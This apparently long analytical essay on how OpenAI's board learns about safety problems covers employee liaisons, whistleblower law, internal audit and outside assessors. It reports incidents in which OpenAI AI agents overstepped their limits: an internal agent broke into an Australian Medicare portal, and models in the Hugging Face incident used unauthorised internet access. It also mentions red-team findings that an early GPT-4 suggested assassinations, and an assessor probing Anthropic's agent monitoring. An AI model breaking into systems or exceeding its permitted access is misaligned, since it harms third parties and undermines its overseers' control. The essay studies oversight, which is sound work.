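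Altman responded to Toner's account at a conference in Geneva in May 2024. He said he disagreed significantly with her recollection, and that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and had discussed its release plans with the board. He also pointed out that the underlying model had been available for months. This doesn't directly contradict Toner, because a board can discuss release plans in general and still be surprised by a particular release.

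Toner said that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked. The company's formal reply did not address this complaint. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, board chair Bret Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", and that an independent review had found that concerns about product safety or security did not cause Altman's dismissal. But directors who can't tell how well safety processes work might have no specific safety concern to cite.

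The last dispute concerns a model that Hagey identified as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

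Murati then made sure that the DSB reviewed the model anyway, AI Directory reported. If Hagey identified the model correctly, this undercuts the assumption that Musk's lawyer put to Schizer about GPT-4 Turbo, because the review took place and the dispute is about what Altman told Murati. She knew whom to ask about his claim and could easily reach that person. A part-time director who heard the same claim might have accepted it.

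Murati accused Altman of saying opposite things to different people, but she also wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him. This makes her testimony more credible, though she has since co-founded a competing AI company.

Altman rejected the general accusation in court, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

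In her deposition, McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and a culture in which others copied the dishonesty. The four incidents support some parts of this account better than others. Altman allegedly gave the directors false information about a safety review in only one of them, the incident involving the GPT-4 enhancements. The directors complain that they were not told about ChatGPT or the Indian test, and Murati's evidence is about what Altman told a fellow executive. Together, the incidents are good evidence that the reporting channel was unreliable, but weaker evidence about Altman's intentions.

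### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. Cade Metz reported this in The New York Times in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

In this case, executives did inform the board, according to Metz. They also told employees at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken no information about customers or partners. Exactly when the directors heard, and how much detail they received, is not public.

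Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, later warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. That answers the charge of concealment, but the directors also needed to know whether a more capable attacker could have used the same route. They could not learn this from management's belief that the hacker acted alone.

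### The 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Documents later tabled in Australia's parliament made it possible to reconstruct much of the sequence, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

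- 19 June (18 June in the United States): The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, turns to the Medicare portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally, during a review of past training and test runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
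- 11 September: The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- 15 September: The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists.
- About 19 September: The prime minister's office learns of the breach, nine days after the email.

OpenAI began the review after the Hugging Face incident and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving Australian agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that it "should have handled our response better".

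It is not publicly known when OpenAI's board or the SSC learned of the breach. They may have heard in August, when the security team documented it, or only after it became a political matter in Australia.

News of the breach may have spread slowly inside the company. Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, in September and did not mention the breach, according to Marles's account in The Guardian, which Bot Mutiny cites. Altman may have known and chosen not to raise it. But if he still did not know weeks after his security team had documented the breach, the board could hardly have relied on him to report it.

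Kwon told the Australian inquiry that staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He also said internal communication "could have been much better", according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Kwon didn't say whether he meant communication between teams, with Altman or with the board. But seeing a breach as technical helps to explain how such news can fail to reach the board. A security engineer may correctly judge that a flaw in a statistics website is minor, but overlook that an AI system breaking into a foreign government's computers is a matter for directors.

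OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at its competitor Anthropic, told the same inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites, so his claim is untested.

### Signs of a failing channel

Oral briefings without documents are an early sign that directors are being sidelined. A director who hears at a meeting that a model passed its tests has nothing to reread when a problem appears, and six months later the people present may remember different things. Managers sometimes have a legitimate reason to avoid written reports, since a document about an unfixed security flaw could leak. They can still keep a dated record in a secure place and let directors read it there.

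A second sign is an approval that nobody can trace. The claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements could be checked because the DSB had made a definite decision on each. If management reports that "safety signed off", directors should be able to see who approved the model, which version they approved and what conditions they set. Legal advice that a review is unnecessary should be traceable too. Murati had to ask Kwon in person whether the lawyers had given that advice, when a written opinion would have shown her at once.

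Directors should also worry when every surprise comes with a harmless explanation. Toner said Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding" one, and that this continued for years before the directors stopped believing him. Each explanation may be true, but a board that keeps a list of them can see whether the same kind of information is repeatedly missing, which is hard to notice when directors deal with each episode separately.

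The clearest warning sign is that directors first learn important news by accident, as they did with ChatGPT on Twitter and the Indian test in a corridor. One such surprise may only mean that a manager misjudged what was important, but directors who keep learning things by chance have to assume that they have missed others. For each serious incident, they can record when staff discovered it, when the chief executive learned of it, and when and from whom the board heard. For the Medicare breach, only the date staff discovered it is public.

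## Hearing from employees through a director

An employee liaison is a director who talks with staff, formally or informally, and carries their concerns to the board. The liaison arranges conversations like the one that happened by chance when an employee stopped a director in a corridor and mentioned the Indian test of GPT-4. The director might have lunch with a research engineer one week and a security analyst the next, ask both what worries them, and tell the board, without naming anyone, about anything that comes up more than once. The board can then ask management for the relevant documents.

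Staff know things that rarely appear in board papers. Management may correctly report that a model passed its safety tests, while the engineer who ran them knows that the team had four days for work it had planned to do in two weeks. Colleagues often know why someone resigned, and whether a manager who invites objections really wants them. But a few conversations can't show how common a problem is, and unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to seek out a director, so a liaison's conversations are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for drawing conclusions.

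Helen Toner called a chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company", in remarks quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Directors who stop trusting the chief executive therefore need another source of information quickly, but building contacts among staff takes months.

The role is usually informal because directors are wary of going around the chief executive, and a standing arrangement to do so can look like distrust. Employees may also talk more freely when nobody takes minutes. British listed companies are an exception. Since 2018, their boards have been expected under the UK Corporate Governance Code to hear from employees through a director appointed from the workforce, a formal panel or a designated outside director, or to explain what they do instead.

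### Who talked with staff at OpenAI

No public OpenAI document names an employee liaison. Tasha McCauley is the person most likely to have done the job, but the suggestion that she regularly spoke with employees comes from a passing remark in an online forum. Her testimony about OpenAI's culture is consistent with that remark, but The Mendocino Voice's report of it doesn't mention a liaison role or explain how the board learned about the culture. If McCauley did have the role, nobody has published its terms, when it began or whether anyone took it over when she left in November 2023.

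The best-documented complaints of that year did not need a liaison, because Ilya Sutskever, who raised them, was a director himself. Toner testified that a starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots.

Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever. Altman is now the only director who works there, so employees have fewer ways to reach the board through a colleague. The nearest official substitute is the "regular engagement" with safety and security teams that OpenAI promised the SSC in 2024. OpenAI has not published how often this happens or who chooses the participants. Paul Christiano may still know some researchers at OpenAI from his years leading its alignment work, but the OpenAI Foundation's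 announcement of his appointment does not mention a duty to talk with staff.

### The Karnofsky arrangement, 2017 to 2021

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, "oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work". The document does not name the other director.

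Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. OpenAI was then small enough that a weekly visitor could get to know many of the staff. He expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally every year, and in more depth after three years if it was considering a renewal. It would ask, among other things, whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

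The arrangement therefore had a named person responsible for it, a routine and a way to judge whether it worked. But Karnofsky's duty was to oversee safety, and talking with employees was only one way to do that. The published terms did not tell staff that they could approach him in confidence, and they did not require him to pass on what staff said.

Karnofsky also had close personal ties to the people he would oversee, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. He lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He may have learned more about OpenAI from his housemates than from its meetings, but an employee with a complaint about either of them would have had good reason not to bring it to him.

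It is unclear how much Karnofsky achieved. In a later forum comment, Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. He added that he was not sure what he could legally share, and that one director's influence is hard to establish. Moskovitz had a stake in the grant's success, and his comment does not identify a decision that Karnofsky changed.

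Karnofsky left in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board that September. Loeber infers in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky picked her to replace him. A reader commented on the essay that the deal covered only three years and had long expired, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not imposed her.

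Whichever of them is right, there is no public evidence that Toner took over the weekly visits or the shared duty to oversee safety. A director who spent part of every week in the office would probably have heard about ChatGPT before its launch a year later.

### How the role decays

Karnofsky's contacts were personal, so OpenAI could not pass them to another director when he left. A liaison without a written mandate may also leave no notes or list of unresolved concerns. A departing director can't transfer employees' trust to a successor, but could at least introduce the successor to them and hand over a file.

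The liaison role weakens as the lab grows, even if the same director works just as hard. Suppose a liaison has four conversations a month, each with a different employee.

| | Early 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | About 375 | About 4,500 |
| Conversations a year | 48 | 48 |
| Share of staff reached | 13% | 1% |
| Chance of meeting at least one of ten employees who know about a problem | 75% | 10% |

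The 2026 headcount comes from an organisation chart that The Information updated in July. The figure of 375 circulated in the press in early 2023 and is less certain, but it falls between two other figures. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an outside tester remembered a "couple hundred" people at OpenAI in 2022, and the company employed 700 in November 2023. If these figures are right, the staff has grown twelvefold, and the liaison would now need 48 conversations a month to reach the same share of employees.

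The last row of the table assumes that the director picks employees at random. A director who concentrated on the safety and security teams would do better at finding safety problems, while one who met only people put forward by management could do much worse. This can happen even if managers aren't hiding anything, because an assistant arranging a director's visit will naturally choose people who are senior, articulate and available.

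A liaison can also lose good contacts when employees leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the company's staff who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. A liaison who relied on that group would have had to find new contacts among people whose colleagues had just left.

Current employees may fear that management will find out they talked to a director. Withholding an employee's name gives little protection in a team of six, where a manager can often guess the source from the complaint.

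Finally, the channel can fail unnoticed if the director who serves as liaison has no duty to report back to employees and the board. Employees who never hear what happened to a concern may assume the director ignored it and keep quiet the next time. The director may also decide alone that a concern is minor and never mention it to the board. The other directors then can't tell whether employees have no concerns or whether their concerns aren't reaching the board.

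### Labenz and GPT-4, 2022

The tester who remembered OpenAI's size was Nathan Labenz, whose company was an OpenAI customer. In August 2022 OpenAI gave him early access to the model it later released as GPT-4. He then joined the red team, a group of outsiders who looked for dangerous behaviour, and he says he worked 80 hours a week on it for two months without pay.

The early version tried to satisfy any request, however harmful. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

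Labenz supported GPT-4's launch but told OpenAI that the company was nowhere close to having the model under control. He asked whether it had set any conditions for releasing the model, and OpenAI would not answer. Friends in AI safety research then advised him to speak to a director.

The director Labenz reached, whom he has not named, had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another member of the red team told OpenAI about the conversation. OpenAI removed Labenz from the team, saying it had heard he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI". When the director looked into the matter, OpenAI's staff told her that Labenz could not be trusted. She thanked him, mentioned his alleged indiscretions and said she would handle it internally from there.

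OpenAI's side is public only through Labenz. His account is fairly generous to the company, and he later praised its safety work, so he does not seem to have been acting out of resentment. OpenAI had a reasonable complaint that he had discussed an unreleased model with friends outside the company, but this had no bearing on whether his findings were correct. The director could have tested several of them herself in an afternoon with the model. At least at first, she instead asked the people he was complaining about, and they told her not to believe him. What she did next is not publicly known.

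### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, unlike Labenz, was an employee. By his account, he first showed his memo on OpenAI's weak security to colleagues and a few leaders. After a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of directors, who pressed management about it. OpenAI's human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed this account in *OpenAI #8*.

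OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They relied on one unnamed source and could not establish what the two were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a planning document on safety. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing it with three outside researchers, and that this was normal practice at OpenAI. He also says the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation".

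Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissal is right without OpenAI's personnel records. The earlier warning matters more for judging whether staff could safely approach the board, and OpenAI's statement did not address it. If Aschenbrenner described it accurately, the company disciplined an employee for taking a security concern to the people with final authority over security. His colleagues would have learned not to take concerns to the board, even though the directors had taken the memo seriously.

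### The exit agreements

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote that he had signed only to avoid losing his. Fortune reported that Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that the agreement would not bind him.

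Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he added. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back equity. His signature weakens his explanation but doesn't disprove it, since chief executives sign long documents they have not read closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

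People who have just left are among the best sources a liaison can have, because they know the work and no longer report to anyone at the company. The agreements removed much of that advantage. They mainly restricted public criticism, but someone with most of their savings at stake might have avoided speaking frankly to a director for fear that doing so breached the agreement.

A working liaison could also have discovered the agreements earlier. Many departing employees saw the terms, so a director who routinely interviewed people who were leaving would have had a good chance of hearing about them. If Altman really did not know about the terms, the director could have told him.

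### The October 2026 letter to the SSC

On 8 October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to the SSC and two other oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They gave these accounts of what had happened, in the letter and in posts that Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected:

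- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluation group, during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Jasmine Wang helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
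- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, and the letter states that he acted "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Its statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

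OpenAI has not published the specific violations. Employers often have legal reasons to say little about individual dismissals, so its silence is weak evidence either way. The researchers say that policies for the investigation were still being written while they worked. If so, "clear policies" is an overstatement. They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about less monitorable models.

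Balesni's case has the most to do with directors. He believed that senior people, including board members, supported what he was doing, and OpenAI dismissed him anyway. He may have misjudged how much of his work they supported, or shared something they had never discussed. Without a written record of what the directors knew and had agreed to, he has little to show in his defence, and neither the directors nor OpenAI can easily show that he overstepped.

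The letter also mentions rumours inside OpenAI about the sharing of a "board-level memo". The researchers say nobody raised this with them before they left, so they had no chance to answer it. The SSC could look into this by reading the investigation file and interviewing the three researchers. If the SSC responded to the letter, its response is not public.

According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. That is about 9% of the staff, and far more people than a liaison could meet in a year. Directors can learn from a petition that a concern is widespread, but they won't learn details such as which test a team skipped.

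### Hotlines and whistleblower law

An anonymous hotline is the usual formal alternative to a liaison. It keeps a record, is open at any hour and does not depend on one director's contacts. But the recipient often can't ask the follow-up questions that would make a report useful, and a detailed report may identify its author.

Who runs the hotline also matters. At companies listed in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee, which is made up of directors, to set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. The act does not require a similar channel for concerns about the safety of AI models.

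In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn*, asking labs for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the officer responsible for the policy, and promised a way to send reports about that officer's conduct to one or more directors. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns.

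California's SB 53 requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees can use it if they honestly think that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". They can also use it to report a suspected breach of the act. The developer must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

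These terms fix two weaknesses of an informal liaison by requiring someone to reply to the employee and to tell the directors. But the channel covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may fall outside it. Labenz, as an outside tester, would not have qualified. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This definition excludes many early signs that a board would want to know about.

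OpenAI's structure complicates who sees the quarterly reports. The act refers to the developer's directors, and OpenAI Group PBC develops the models. Two SSC members, Kolter and Christiano, only observe that company's board. Kolter should still see the reports, but Christiano might not.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against covered employees. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That could help an employee who, like Aschenbrenner, suspects that the company's stated reason for the dismissal is not the real one. But the act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention directors separately, and a court might have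 to decide whether a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board counts as a person with authority over its staff.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but a dangerous decision about an AI model may be legal. The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers breaches of the AI Act. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but it does not require them to tell the board.

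These protections mostly help after the employer has acted. A former xAI engineer sued the company in California in June 2026, alleging that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reported that his warnings covered discriminatory bias and other risks of the Grok chatbot as well as safety. If he wins, he may get compensation, but the decision will come long after a director could have used his warnings.

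### The case against a liaison

Managers have good reasons to dislike the role. Employees who lose an ordinary argument about priorities can take it to a director, and a team leader who expects this may avoid unpopular decisions. A director's casual question can also sound like an instruction. If a director asks an engineer why a test is taking so long, the engineer may drop other work to finish it, even though the director isn't responsible for the schedule.

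Rumour is a harder problem. A director who hears the same story from four employees may think four people have confirmed it, when all four heard it from a fifth. The manager it concerns may never get to reply, because the liaison has promised not to reveal the source. Once a few directors have privately decided that an executive is untrustworthy, it is difficult to give that executive a fair hearing. Confidential conversations can give boards the same one-sided information they complain of getting from management.

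Each conversation may also spread confidential material. A memo about weak security would help an attacker. Directors also often have other jobs, which can create conflicts of interest. Loeber argued in 2023 that Adam D'Angelo should have left OpenAI's board because his AI chat platform, Poe, partly competed with the company. D'Angelo stayed, and there is no evidence that he misused anything he learned. But a lab could reasonably refuse to let a director with such ties collect unfiltered details about its unreleased models.

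These objections are strongest against an informal role, where nobody has agreed what the director may ask, keep or pass on. Written limits can deal with most of the interference and secrecy, but they can't prevent rumour. A liaison should therefore treat an employee's story as a reason to look for documents, and let the manager concerned respond before the board draws any conclusion.

### What a written mandate should contain

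The board or its safety committee should appoint two directors to hear from employees, so that employees still have someone to contact if one director resigns or has a conflict of interest. Neither should be an employee or have ties to a competitor. At OpenAI, both would naturally come from the SSC, and at least one should be a member who does not also sit on the company's board.

The liaisons should be free to choose whom they meet. They could draw some names at random from the full staff list and pick others from the safety and security teams. They should also offer a conversation to everyone who leaves those teams. They should hold more meetings as the staff grows, and outside testers should be able to talk to them too.

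Employees need a written assurance that talking to a liaison does not breach any confidentiality agreement and that the company won't discipline them for it. The board can support this by having the committee review every proposed dismissal from the safety and security teams before it takes effect. If the review covers everyone, it doesn't reveal to management which employees have spoken to a director. The committee would check only for retaliation, and managers would still decide ordinary performance questions.

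To protect secrets, the liaisons should read sensitive documents on the company's secure systems and take no copies. They should keep their notes where management can't read them. The mandate should bar them from giving instructions to staff and list the few situations in which they may break a confidence, such as an immediate danger to life, so that employees know the limits before they speak.

Finally, the liaisons should tell each employee within a month what they did about the concern, even if they decided not to act. Every quarter, they should give the committee a written list of the concerns, without names, and what became of each. The list should include the number of conversations and the teams they covered, so that the committee can tell a quarter with few problems from one in which hardly anyone talked.

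## Checking what the board is told

An employee's complaint is only a lead, and management's report comes from the people whose work is in question. Directors therefore need someone who can examine the records or the models to find out what happened. They can arrange this in four main ways, which differ mostly in how much control management keeps.

| Check | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sees the result first | How management can narrow it |
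|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, a unit that reports to the board | The company | The head of audit, with the board's approval | Usually the managers under audit, who comment on a draft | Withholding records, or influencing the auditors' budget and careers |
| Advisers hired by the board | The company, on the board's instructions | The board | The board | Choosing which documents and staff the advisers see |
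| Outside assessors | The company or the assessor's donors | Usually management, by negotiation | Usually management, unless the contract names the board | Limiting dates, data, interviews and publication |
| Directors' own use of the models | The company, at little cost | The director | The director | Offering a guided demonstration or a better-behaved version |

The company pays for most of this checking, as it pays for the audit of its accounts. Who pays matters less than who can dismiss the checkers and who can change their findings before directors read them.

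### Internal audit and the three lines

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line manages the risk directly, and at an AI lab it consists of the teams that train models and launch products. The second line, such as a safety or security team, monitors the risk and both helps and challenges the first line. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in that work and tells the board whether the company's controls are adequate.

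OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second line. Its members are OpenAI leaders, and under the *Preparedness Framework* the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) objected that the framework at the time let the chief executive control the group's membership, even though the board relied on the group for information to counterbalance the chief executive. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected from removal, and that a separate fund pay for their work. These changes would help members speak freely, but members would still be judging safeguards they had recommended, which is why companies also have auditors.

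In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2023), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for a third line at AI labs. Schuett says that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and that developers did not seem to follow established practice in managing risk. Internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors.

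An auditor might have noticed that the tests in the Hugging Face incident were unmonitored. Comparing a list of all tests on powerful models with a list of the monitored ones would have revealed the gap, even if the auditor had not foreseen the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke in.

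Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability. The last limit may be the hardest to fix at an AI lab. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a test took place, but judging whether it was a good test takes skills that labs badly want for research. Capture is easier to guard against. If the board appoints and dismisses the head of audit and sets their pay, the chief executive has less influence over that person, although auditors may still hope to move to a team they are checking.

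A lab also has to decide whether its auditors should be employees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between independence and information security. Outside contractors depend less on the chief executive for their careers, but they take knowledge of the lab with them when they leave.

Few labs disclose a third line, or internal audit team, for model safety. Microsoft is the clearest exception. Its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 made its rules for dangerous models subject to independent internal audit. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 did not describe such a team. In October 2024 Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. It also promised more frequent internal reviews, but did not say that an audit unit reporting to the board would do them. Meta and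 Google's parent, Alphabet, have internal auditors who report to directors, as large listed companies usually do, but neither company's 2025 framework gave those auditors a role in judging dangerous models.

Stock exchange rules could change this a little if more labs go public. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, though Nasdaq does not. But an audit team set up for a listing would normally start with the accounts.

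### Advisers hired by the board

Internal auditors mostly work through a yearly plan, but a board with a specific suspicion can hire a law firm or technical consultants to investigate it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets a listed company's audit committee hire its own advisers and requires the company to pay them, so management can't stop an inquiry by refusing to pay. The law gives safety committees no equivalent right. OpenAI's nonprofit might be able to pay advisers with the resources it has a right to receive from the company.

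OpenAI's board has used this method at least once. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review of Altman's dismissal that Taylor later cited in reply to Toner. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusions. The two directors had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they were in a difficult position to judge the dispute.

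According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. There is no public sign that the SSC, which oversees the inquiry, hired its own adviser. Even if CrowdStrike did excellent work, an adviser hired by management answers management's questions, and the directors might have asked different ones, such as why a warning in May had not reached senior staff.

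### Outside assessors

Most outside assessments also begin with an agreement between the assessor and management. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A director would learn most from the private report, but would have to know it existed and ask for it.

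*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It concludes that even the best current assessments lack features standard in other industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information.

Some outside assessors now work inside the labs, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "embedded assessment". In the first, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second was the investigation at OpenAI.

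### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's and METR's accounts give this sequence for 2026:

- Late May: A team at OpenAI notices the message board and unauthorised internet access.
- 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage. The leaders handling it don't know about the message board, and testing soon resumes.
- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in.
- 19–20 July: An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connects its own models to the break-in.
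- 21 July: OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its involvement.
- 29 July: METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agree terms with OpenAI and start work at its offices.
- 26 August: OpenAI and METR publish separate reports.

No date is public for when the SSC first heard.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

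The questions were about what the models did and why. The agreement excluded the early signs in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal inquiry. The directors therefore got an independent account of the models' behaviour but had to rely on management to describe its own conduct. OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident, and said it was still reviewing what had happened. The admission counts in its favour, but no outsider checked whether the explanation was complete.

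OpenAI first gave METR about 285 records of agents' activity. Because METR noted in its drafts that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and eventually provided about 1,300. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems or question the main model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

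OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, while METR could tell readers whether the removals mattered. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also admitted that its staff knew the report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An assessor invited by the board would have less reason to worry about offending management.

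In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood, and requested an answer by 24 September.

### The access OpenAI promised and delivered

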